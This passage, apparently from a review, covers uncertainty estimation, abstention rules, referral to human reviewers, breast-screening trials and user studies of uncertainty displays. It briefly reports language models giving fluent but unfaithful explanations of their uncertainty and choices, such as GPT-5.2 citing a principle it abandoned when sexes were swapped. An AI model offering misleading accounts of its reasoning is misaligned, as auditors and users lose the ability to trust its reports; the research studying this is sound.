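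Schiller and colleagues tested attributions that measure how much a feature's contribution varies across an ensemble. In one test, they replaced the features with the highest attributions and measured the change in uncertainty. In another, they made one feature abnormal and checked whether its attribution rose. On data about wine, five attribution methods had broadly similar scores on the first test, but two of them, SHAP and LIME, failed the second because they ranked the abnormal feature lower, on average, than before the change. For images of handwritten digits, the researchers inverted patches of pixels, and all four methods tested failed the second test. That test assumes an inverted patch makes the model less certain, which may be false. These results don't apply directly to Watson and colleagues' shares or to either CLUE.

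*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an attribution is faithful only if its scores predict the effects of changes to the input within a set tolerance and the model's training covered changes of that kind. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that accepted criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. An auditor should therefore choose the test before seeing the results. Otherwise, a provider could report only a test that its method passes.

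### Fluent explanations that may be wrong

A language model can write a convincing explanation of its uncertainty that has little to do with the actual cause. Sun and colleagues tested for this by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into claims and evidence. They measured how much each inserted word changed the model's entropy and checked whether the explanation mentioned that word. If explanations are faithful, they should mention words that change the entropy more often than words that don't.

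With a plain prompt, the correlations ranged from −0.130 to −0.028 across three models and two datasets, so the explanations tended to mention the words that mattered less. With CLUE, they ranged from 0.005 to 0.102. This is an improvement, but even at 0.102, mentions account for only about 1% of the variation in entropy changes. The version with steered attention was more faithful than the other version, but people ranked it slightly lower for overall quality, so an explanation's appeal is a poor guide to its accuracy.

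Models also often fail to mention missing information. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models gave 471 answers to questions that left out necessary context, and 52% of the answers were wrong. Only 27 answers stated an assumption or noted what was missing.

The evidence on explanations of answers is more encouraging. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how 18 other models would respond to slightly altered cases. Seeing a model's explanation of its original answer eliminated 11–37% of the prediction errors. However, 5–15% of explanations misled every predictor. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The study tested explanations of choices, so it provides only indirect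 evidence about explanations of uncertainty.

Researchers can investigate why a model is uncertain by reading its activations, without relying on the model's own explanation. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) identifies directions in the activations associated with ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. Pushing the activations along these directions made models hesitate even on simple questions, so the directions influence behaviour. But a reading of "missing information" may still be the wrong diagnosis for a given question. To check it, a tester would have to supply the information and see whether the reading falls and the answer improves.

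An explanation can be useful even if it describes the model's computation inaccurately. A fact-checker who learns that two documents conflict can read both and decide which is more reliable, whatever caused the model's uncertainty. But an auditor who needs to know why the model was uncertain can't rely on the same explanation unless it has passed a test like those above.

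## Abstaining and referring cases to a person

A system can abstain instead of explaining why it is uncertain, in which case a person usually decides. Someone has to set the level of uncertainty at which the system refers a case.

Suppose an error carries a loss of 1 and a referral carries a loss of *c*. If the system's answer has a chance *r* of being wrong, using it has an expected loss of *r*, so referral is better whenever *r* exceeds *c*. This is Chow's rule, which Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, trace to a 1970 paper by Chow. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p* of "yes", the chance that the more likely answer is wrong is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. The system therefore refers cases where *p* lies between *c* and 1 − *c*, such as 20% to 80% if *c* is 0.2. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*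 (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter outside that range. For example, the system answers "yes" at both 88% and 96%.

The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. Suppose a missed case has a loss of 4, a needless test 1 and a referral 0.4. If *p* is the probability that the case is positive, the expected loss is 4*p* for answering "no" and 1 − *p* for answering "yes". Both exceed 0.4 when *p* is between 10% and 60%, so cases in that range are the ones to refer.

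Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. Suppose the rule refers cases with more than a 20% chance of error. If a system reports a 10% chance where the true chance is 25%, it will keep cases that it should refer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the probabilities make the rule suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

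### The risk-coverage curve

An auditor can test abstention on a reference set by ranking the cases from least to most certain and counting the errors that remain as the system refers more of them. Suppose a system makes 80 errors in 1,000 cases:

| Least certain cases referred | Share decided by the system | Errors among decided cases | Error rate among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80 | 8.0% |
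| 100 | 90% | 50 | 5.6% |
| 200 | 80% | 30 | 3.75% |
| 400 | 60% | 12 | 2.0% |

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate in the last column against the share of cases the system decides. Researchers call that share "coverage", which is different from the coverage of a prediction set. If the system referred cases at random, the curve would stay flat at about 8%. If it referred every error first, the error rate would reach zero after 80 referrals.

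The table also shows where referrals would stop under Chow's rule. The error rate is 30% in the first 100 referred cases, 20% in the next 100, and 9% (18 errors) in the next 200. If an error costs 1 and a referral costs 0.15, only the first two groups are worth referring. Referring them leaves 30 errors, so the total cost is 30 + 200 × 0.15 = 60, compared with 80 for no referrals and 72 for 400.

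Organisations often find it hard to put a number on the burden of a referral. They can instead set a maximum error rate and let the system decide as many cases as possible within it, or set the share of cases the system decides and minimise the errors. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which refers cases whose chance of error is above a threshold.

The curve depends only on the order of the cases, so, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) notes, recalibration methods that keep the order of the scores can't fix a bad ranking. Chow's rule still requires calibration, because it compares *c* with the actual chance of error.

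### When the reviewer is wrong too

The 3.75% covers only the cases the system decides. The table below adds the reviewer's errors on the 200 referred cases, 50 of which the system would have got wrong.

| Reviewer's error rate on the referred cases | Reviewer's errors | Total errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30 |
| 10% | 20 | 50 |
| 20% | 40 | 70 |
| 30% | 60 | 90 |

If the reviewer is wrong 30% of the time, the organisation pays for 200 reviews and ends up with more errors than the system would have made alone. Referral reduces errors only if the reviewer's error rate is below 25%, the system's own error rate on the referred cases. A provider could truthfully advertise an error rate of 3.75% in all four situations.

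A reviewer's average accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on referred cases, because cases that are hard for a machine may also be hard for people. Sarah Verboom, the lead researcher of a Dutch breast screening study, told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists made more mistakes on the scans that the AI was less certain about.

The cost of a referral, *c*, should therefore include both the reviewer's time and chance of error. If the time costs 0.05 and the reviewer is wrong in 10% of cases, *c* is 0.15, as above. If the reviewer is wrong in 20% of cases, *c* is 0.25, and only the first 100 cases are worth referring.

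Learning to defer goes further by estimating the reviewer's chance of error separately for each case. The developer needs past cases that have both a known answer and the reviewer's own answer, and trains the system to refer a case when

machine's chance of error > reviewer's chance of error + cost of the reviewer's time

Suppose a system has a 25% chance of being wrong about each of two X-rays. One is blurred, and a radiologist would have a 30% chance of being wrong about it. The other shows an unusual implant that radiologists recognise, so their chance of being wrong is only 2%. A rule with a fixed *c* treats the two X-rays alike, but a system trained with learning to defer would refer only the second.

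This method needs more data than Chow's rule, and a model of one radiologist may not fit a different one. Using the system creates another form of the selective-labels problem. The reviewer stops seeing the cases that the system decides, so nobody learns whether the reviewer would now do better on them.

### Breast screening with a risk score

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could choose which scans need the second reader. The AI used a risk score, which is different from an uncertainty estimate. A scan with an obvious tumour has a high risk and little uncertainty, so a system following Chow's rule would not refer it.

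In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a design in which software called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The AI never cleared or recalled anyone by itself. Radiologists saw the score and, for scans scored 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas.

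Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group (about 1.2 per woman) and 83,231 under standard double reading (about 2.1 per woman). They found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the double-reading group. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, January 2026) gives the final results, from almost 106,000 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the top of that interval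 is an 18% increase, so the AI procedure passed. Chance could easily explain the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, although Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Most of the gain comes from the additional cancers found at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. The trial tested the whole procedure, including the scores and marks shown to radiologists, so its results don't separate out the effect of choosing between one and two readers.

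### Breast screening with an uncertainty estimate

*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how Verboom and colleagues used an uncertainty estimate to decide which mammograms an AI model would read alone. They applied the model to 41,469 past Dutch screening examinations, using half of the patients to set thresholds and the other half to test them. The model estimated the probability of cancer, and the researchers measured its uncertainty by the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. When uncertainty was low, the AI alone would clear the woman or recall her for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists would read the scan.

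The AI would have decided 38% of examinations. The recall rate would have been 23.6 per 1,000 examinations and the detection rate 6.6, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 for standard double reading. The chance that the model ranked a scan with cancer above one without it was 0.96 when the model was certain and 0.87 when it was uncertain, so the uncertainty estimate identified scans on which the model was less reliable.

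Sorting by uncertainty is different from sorting by risk. Cancer was nearly as common among the uncertain examinations (8.6 per 1,000) as among the certain ones (9.8 per 1,000). By contrast, earlier studies using the MASAI software found 87–90% of screen-detected cancers in the tenth of scans with the top risk score. The entropy used to sort the examinations measures total uncertainty, so it doesn't separate ambiguous scans from unfamiliar ones.

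In the test data, the AI would have confidently cleared one woman with cancer, a 52-year-old with an early form of breast cancer that screening had detected. The first of her two radiologists had also seen nothing suspicious. Because the study used old records, it doesn't show how radiologists would perform if they read only uncertain scans. Verboom calls for a prospective trial.

### A statistical limit on missed cancers

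Another approach keeps the risk score but limits the cancer rate among the women the system clears. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to dismiss the clearest negatives without review. The model dismisses a case only if every image scores below a threshold. During training, the method repeatedly recalculates this threshold and penalises the model when an image with cancer scores close to it.

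On 5,997 Canadian cases, the model could dismiss 19.7% while aiming to keep 98% of cancers for review. A version trained on data from the United States and Australia could dismiss only 13.0% of the Canadian cases, which suggests how much distribution shift can reduce the share of cases a model can dismiss.

The researchers calculate an upper limit on the cancer rate in the dismissed group with 99% confidence. If none of 1,000 dismissed women has cancer, the limit is about 0.46%. That would mean little in ordinary screening, since radiologists in MASAI's standard group found cancer in 0.51% of all women. A limit below 0.1% would require about 4,600 dismissed women, none with cancer. Cancer was much more common in the study's two datasets, at 2.5% and 4.1% of cases, so a given limit looks more impressive there than in a normal programme.

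### Unequal effects

Abstention can lower the average error rate without helping the group with the highest error rate. Suppose the 1,000 cases in the example come from a group of 900 people with 60 errors and a group of 100 with 20 errors. The 200 referred cases consist of 190 from the large group, with 49 errors, and 10 from the small group, with one error. Among the cases the algorithm still decides, the error rate falls from 6.7% to 1.5% in the large group but rises from 20% to 21% in the small one.

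Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found in five datasets of images and text that letting a model abstain can widen gaps in accuracy between groups. In one task, a model judged whether one sentence follows from another and could abstain on half the cases. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a task of recognising hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more.

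A model can be confidently wrong when it relies on a misleading clue. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It then confidently misses the fluid in patients without a tube, and these may be the patients nobody has diagnosed or treated yet.

Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with a quantity called the margin, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Suppose each group's margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the model abstains when its confidence is below 1:

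| Group's average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% |

Abstention removes the answers in the middle, leaving mostly right answers in the first group and mostly wrong ones in the third. The best remedy found was to train models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. This training requires knowing people's groups. An auditor who knows the groups in a reference set can at least draw a separate risk-coverage curve for each.

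A system can also refer some groups more often than others. In the Dutch study, the AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. Two radiologists would therefore have read their mammograms more often than other women's, which may be an advantage. MASAI did not record race or ethnicity, so its data can't show whether the procedure worked equally well across ethnic groups.

Whether a referral is a burden depends on what happens next. A woman won't notice a second radiologist reading her scan, but if she is recalled, she has to go back for more imaging. Shafie and colleagues cite a Canadian analysis of screening every two years from age 40 to 74, which estimated 1,484 recalls and 191 biopsies for every 1,000 women. About 126 of those biopsies would find no cancer. A loan applicant referred for manual review may have to wait for the money. If the lender counts only its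 staff's time in *c*, it will refer too many people. A provider can also use referrals to hide a refusal of service, since Rabanser shows that it can make a model artificially uncertain about chosen groups.

### Three accidents

Gray uses three accidents to argue that machines should express uncertainty when they share control with people. He draws on official investigations to describe the accidents, but his suggestions about what might have prevented them are conjecture.

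The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which adjusted the aircraft's control surfaces when it detected a possible stall. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. Two aircraft crashed after the sensor gave false readings and the pilots could not shut MCAS off completely. Gray suggests that the crashes might not have happened if the software had allowed for a faulty sensor. But a faulty sensor can give steady, plausible readings, so the software would have needed something to compare them with. A warning would also have been of limited use to pilots who couldn't turn the system off. Giving the pilots full control seems at least as important as improving the uncertainty estimate.

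The autopilot on Air France 447 abstained by disengaging. The clearer information Gray recommends might have helped the pilots identify the airspeed problem, but it would not have given them practice at flying by hand at 38,000 feet. Gray cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", which warns that people may forget how to do a task they are expected to take over in an emergency.

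In Chow's rule, the penalty for referring a case includes the reviewer's chance of error, which is high when the reviewer is out of practice and has only seconds to act. A radiologist can take time over an uncertain scan, but the operator of a vehicle may have to act at once. If a vehicle's control system has any early sign of trouble, it should therefore hand over while the operator still has time to respond. Operators also need regular practice, which is the only one of these measures that helps if a sensor fails without warning.

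The third accident followed repeated false alarms. In 2015, two cars collided on the Smiler, a rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, and two people needed leg amputations. Engineers had designed the safety system to be cautious, and it had often stopped the ride when nothing was wrong. Staff came to distrust it and overrode a justified stop. Gray suggests that they might have trusted it more if it had distinguished between detecting that the track was unsafe and being unable to confirm that it was safe.

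Suppose the system stops the ride 100 times and the track is blocked once, so 1% of the alarms are right. Suppose also that staff see "sensor unclear" at 90 of the stops and "car on track" at the other ten. If the real blockage is among the ten, "car on track" is right 10% of the time, and staff have more reason to heed it. But if the blockage is among the 90, "sensor unclear" could make staff even more willing to override the alarm. The park could find out which is more likely by checking what the sensors showed in past stops and test blockages. Staff would still have to inspect the track after either message, because "sensor unclear" doesn't mean that the track is clear.

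## Whether people catch more errors when shown uncertainty

A system that abstains sends only some cases to a person. Many systems instead show the user every answer with an uncertainty estimate and let them decide which answers to accept. Designers hope this will reduce overreliance, the acceptance of a system's output when it is wrong. Researchers have tested the idea with medical questions, fact-checking, puzzles, lie detection and image labelling. Their results conflict, partly because the studies measure different things.

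### Why less agreement isn't better checking

Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A user who rejects an answer gives the opposite one.

| Display | Right answers she accepts | Wrong answers she accepts | Her final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| General warning on every answer | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| Warning on likely errors | 90% | 60% | 75% |

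Both kinds of warning reduce overreliance equally, from 27 wrong answers accepted to 18. But the general warning also makes her reject 28 right answers instead of 7, which leaves her worse off than with no warning. The acceptance gap, the share of right answers a person accepts minus the share of wrong ones, distinguishes the two warnings. It is zero in the first two rows and 30 points in the third.

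In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) describe an early experiment in which Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed people an AI system's confidence scores. People accepted high-confidence advice more often than low-confidence advice, but the scores did not improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the system.

Final accuracy is also a flawed measure, because a justified decision can turn out wrong. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who investigates a possible melanoma because missing one would be so harmful. If the patient turns out to have psoriasis, the doctor gets a lower score when only correct diagnoses count.

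Some studies also record whether people check sources, and most have participants rate how much they trust the system. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, reported trust explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the system's predictions, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

### Uncertainty by word, by step or for the whole answer

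In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people in the United States, none of whom had a medical job, to answer eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Each question came with a response that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, and half of the responses were wrong. People could follow links in the response or search the web.

A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty estimate. Another quarter saw shading on words the model had given a low probability. A third group saw a diagram of the reasoning steps with a percentage on each, and the fourth saw one bar for the whole answer.

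| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |
| Percentage for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Bar for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |

Because half of the responses were right, people's final accuracy depends on how much more often they accept right answers than wrong ones, not on how often they agree overall. It equals 50% plus half of that difference. Shading raised agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, but about equally for right and wrong answers, so it couldn't improve accuracy. The bar appears to have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but chance could explain the difference. Final accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups.

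People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty. They also followed fewer links, although the paper's figures for link clicks are inconsistent. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram itself as a check. If so, participants relied on the model's estimates of its own reasoning instead of an outside source, and the researchers warn that such estimates can be overconfident. People who saw the diagram were no less accurate, but they were less confident in their own answers than people who saw no uncertainty.

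The study can't isolate the effect of detail because the three displays also differed in other ways. The shading used token probabilities, while the other two displays used percentages that the model generated as text, and each display had its own visual format. The questions may also have been too hard for any display to help. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got half of the answers right, about what guessing would produce.

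### Hedges in the right places and the wrong ones

Poelitz and colleagues studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI system picks it out from 24 similar ones. If the person asks for "the pink spiral" and two pieces match, the system may choose the wrong one. In their version, the person couldn't see which piece the system had placed.

They showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people in the United Kingdom, who said how they would respond to each placement. The system, GPT-4.1, had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions:

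| What people saw | Accepted right pieces | Accepted wrong pieces | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| Message with a description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| Description, with hedges placed using the true answers | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |
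| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 points |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones at all. A precise description of the piece reduced acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points and hardly affected acceptance of right ones. The description contained no uncertainty estimate, but it helped because people could compare it with the piece they wanted.

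Hedges helped further when the researchers used the true answers to decide where to add them. They added an expression of doubt to about half of the wrong placements and to none of the right ones, which no real system could do. In a realistic version, they asked the model for a probability for each piece and added the same hedge whenever the entropy of those probabilities exceeded a threshold. This method flagged 42 placements, of which 29 were wrong. That 69% error rate was barely above the 64% rate for all placements.

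People still paid attention to these hedges. When a right placement had a hedge, acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. When a wrong placement had no hedge, acceptance rose from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the lack of a hedge as reassurance. Chance could explain the differences between this version and the description alone. But the 10-point gap was reliably smaller than the 37-point gap with well-placed hedges, so the choice of which placements to hedge made a large difference.

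Most placements were wrong, so a person who rejected all of them would have been right about 64% of the time, if any response other than acceptance counts as a rejection. People shown well-placed hedges did only slightly better, at about 67%, and those shown hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did worse, at about 54%. The participants were also judging recordings; in a live task, each unnecessary question to the system would have taken time.

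### Confidence unrelated to accuracy

Some experimenters isolate the effect of stated confidence by making it independent of whether the advice is right. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues did this with a fictitious lie detector in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025). Each of 373 people read ten statements about events such as surgery or a car accident, along with the detector's verdict on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). They then gave their own verdict on the same scale. The detector was right 89% of the time for some people and 54% of the time for the others.

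On average, people moved the algorithm's verdicts of lying 19 points towards truthful, but moved its verdicts of truthfulness only 5 points towards lying. They departed further from verdicts that were more confident. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people reject confident accusations.

The measure itself produces part of this pattern. Someone who ignored the detector and always answered 0 would differ from an undecided verdict by about 5 points and from a very confident one by about 45. Anyone who gives the detector only partial weight will therefore seem to reject confident verdicts more strongly. The difference between accusations and verdicts of truthfulness is harder to explain this way. That difference may reflect a habit of believing people, or reluctance to call someone a liar. The researchers also found that the pattern depended on the detector's accuracy, but this result disappeared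 when they put back the 120 people they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks.

People who saw the accurate detector's verdicts were clearly worse at separating lies from truths than the detector alone, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.90. With the weak detector, people scored 0.57 and the detector 0.54, a difference that chance could explain. Earlier research found that untrained people detect lies at about chance level, so their corrections to a good detector were mostly noise. In a 2021 experiment that Loconte and colleagues cite, a classifier was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

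Stated certainty was also unrelated to correctness in Warren and colleagues' experiment. Each participant judged eight claims, and the AI system's predictions were wrong for half of them, equally often with high and low certainty. Participants still accepted 63% of the high-certainty predictions and 47% of the low-certainty ones. A careless or dishonest provider could therefore influence users with a certainty figure unrelated to whether the system is right.

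### Putting the evidence within reach

In Warren and colleagues' study, participants accepted 73% of the correct predictions and only 36% of the wrong ones. For each claim, they chose between using the prediction and doing more research. They saw the prediction, a certainty percentage and one of three texts: an explanation of the uncertainty, an explanation of the prediction, or a sentence repeating the prediction and percentage. They could also open two documents with the evidence for the prediction on the same page.

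The type of explanation did not detectably change how often people accepted right or wrong predictions. People reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, the explanation in 52% and the certainty percentage in 31%. About 64% of the 208 participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that put the sources behind links, 10–28% of people followed those links.

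People read less when they had a real explanation. Of those without one, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The groups with real explanations didn't accept detectably more wrong predictions, perhaps because the explanations quoted or summarised the documents and people could notice when the two didn't match.

Every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 38-point acceptance gap the evidence caused. The researchers had also chosen short, relevant documents and told people to treat them as reasonably reliable. Because the sources weren't named, some participants looked for other signs of quality and found documents with statistics more credible, a habit that would be easy to exploit on a real website.

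The contrast with the medical study suggests that access to information isn't enough. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants could search the whole web, but they had to find a relevant page and understand it, which was much harder than the fact-checkers' task of working from two short documents.

### Prediction sets as advice

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people that tested whether prediction sets help people make decisions. In one task, people identified an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds. In the others, they named the emotion in a Reddit comment or said what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to.

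Some people had no help, some saw the model's three most likely labels, and some saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers designed both kinds of list to include the correct label about equally often. The conformal sets were shorter when the model was more certain, and they averaged 1.7 to 2.5 labels depending on the task.

People shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown three labels in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations of individual scores. They outperformed people with no help by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. The sets didn't consistently save time.

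These gains don't show that people caught the model's errors. Cresswell and colleagues found the largest benefit when the set contained a single label, which people could copy. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was more accurate than the people using its sets. In the emotion task it was right 67.2% of the time. People also saw the correct answer after every response, so they could learn how much to trust the sets. Most users of real systems don't get feedback that quickly.

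Another proposal lets people choose only from the set. Straitouri and colleagues tested it in 2023 with simulated experts. According to Hullman and colleagues, a later experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez found that real people were more accurate under this restriction. But the restriction prevents users from correcting the system when the set is wrong. With 95% coverage, five sets in 100 leave out the true label, and a doctor who recognised the missing diagnosis couldn't enter it.

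Sets can also help with some groups of cases more than others. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, a 2024 study, grouped cases by age in one task. People's accuracy improved most for the younger group, on which the model was also most accurate. It improved less for the older group and for cases of unknown age, and in some comparisons it fell when the sets had equal coverage for every group. Equal coverage can help groups unequally, probably because a model needs longer sets to reach the same coverage where it is weaker, and longer sets are less useful. In Cresswell and colleagues' emotion task, a version with longer sets lowered people's accuracy from 59.1% to 56.9%.

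Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a prediction set doesn't determine how someone should use it. Suppose a doctor gives diagnosis A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6, then sees the set {B, C} from a system with 95% coverage. She might divide the 95% between B and C in proportion to her initial beliefs, which gives 63% for B and 32% for C. Another doctor might ignore A and consider B and C equally likely. If treating C is worthwhile when its probability is above 40%, only the second doctor would treat it.

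A cautious doctor could choose the action whose worst result across the diagnoses in the set is least bad. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this is the best strategy for someone who wants protection against the worst case and knows only the set and its coverage. For everyone else, the best way to use a set is undefined, whereas a doctor can combine calibrated probabilities directly with the harm of each error. The 95% is also an average over many patients, and a doctor who has examined a particular patient may have good reason to think the set is more or less reliable in that case.

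### Learning from an overcautious system

People might also learn to judge their own certainty better by seeing uncertainty estimates. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 novices who estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed "blasts", immature cells that can indicate cancer. They practised first with the true answers and then with the predictions of an AI system that was right about 94% of the time. Finally, they judged new images without either.

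One group saw the system's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. A second saw calibrated probabilities, over 80% of which were at most 10% or at least 90%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the cautious probabilities improved people's calibration. The miscalibration part of the Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041 for the people who saw them and didn't improve in the other groups. According to the researchers' fitted curve, when a typical participant gave a 95% probability that a cell was a blast before seeing the system's predictions, it was one about 70% of the time. When she gave 95% after seeing them, it was a blast about 83% of the time.

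Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in every group, with no clear difference between groups. People who saw the cautious probabilities had learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells to doubt more. The test took place in the same session, so the improvement may not last.

The experiment measured unaided judgement, so it doesn't show that a cautious display helps people catch a system's errors. Such a display might instead make checking worse, because users who saw 70% for predictions that were right 94% of the time would have reason to overrule the system too often. The paper cites earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions with help from an AI system that exaggerated its confidence. The display that is best for teaching may therefore be a poor choice for checking decisions. The paper recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and having providers disclose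 any adjustment.

### Words, numbers and pictures

The same uncertainty can appear as a percentage, a count, a picture, an interval or a phrase. Counts, also called natural frequencies, make it easier to combine several rates. Suppose 10% of a system's answers are wrong, and it flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, the system flags 8 of the 10 wrong ones and 18 of the 90 right ones. So only 8 of the 26 flagged answers, or 31%, are wrong, although many people would guess from the percentages that a flagged answer is probably wrong.

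An icon array, such as the picture of 100 figures that Gray recommends, shows the same counts. Hullman and colleagues cite several experiments in which people benefited from seeing probability as separate, countable outcomes, but they add that the choice of display often changes people's reading of a probability by only a few percentage points. The experiments on AI advice described above used percentages, bars, shading, lists and phrases, so they don't show whether counts or icons help users catch a system's errors.

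Intervals show that the estimate itself is uncertain, but they are easy to misread. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that even researchers misinterpret 95% confidence intervals.

Words are easy to understand but imprecise. "I'm not sure" could mean 40% or 80%, and a system that adds the phrase when its uncertainty passes some threshold reduces a scale to two values. Small changes in wording can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues report that in an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but...".

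Some participants in the medical study used the shading to decide where to look, while others found it distracting. Several also complained that they didn't know how the system had calculated its uncertainty, a problem that a better visual display wouldn't have solved.

### What the results depend on

These experiments disagree mostly because they differ in what the user knows, how good the uncertainty estimate is, and how well the user can check the algorithm's decision.

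A user can correct a system only if she has information that it lacks or has failed to use. In the photograph task, people were more accurate than the model even without help. In lie detection, they could add almost nothing and would have done better by accepting every verdict from the accurate detector. As with referred cases, overruling flagged answers improves accuracy only if the user is right about them more often than the system is.

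An uncertainty signal also has to separate right answers from wrong ones. People responded to the puzzle system's hedges and the fact-checking system's percentages even when these contained little or no information about errors. A change in users' behaviour is therefore no evidence that a signal is informative. Before showing a signal to users, developers should test it on cases with known answers to see how reliably it assigns more uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones.

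Users also need to be able to check an answer quickly and tell whether it is wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and a user has time to check 20. If she picks them at random, she will look at about two wrong answers. If she checks the 20 least certain answers and five of those are wrong, she will look at five. But if she recognises only 40% of the errors she looks at, she will catch two, about as many as if she had checked at random and recognised every error. For such a user, showing a relevant document beside the answer may help more than improving the uncertainty estimate.

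## Auditing reported uncertainty from outside

A user who checks the least certain answers first relies on the provider to report uncertainty honestly. An outside auditor can test whether it does, but how well she can test this depends on what the provider lets her see.

| Access | What she can test | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures | Whether the provider's test was large enough to support its claim | Whether the figures are true |
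| Queries | Calibration, coverage and abstention on her own cases | Whether customers get the same system |
| Logged decisions with later outcomes | Calibration on real cases over time, and which people the system refers | Outcomes for people the provider refused |
| The model itself | How the software computes each probability and interval | Real outcomes, unless she also has the logs |

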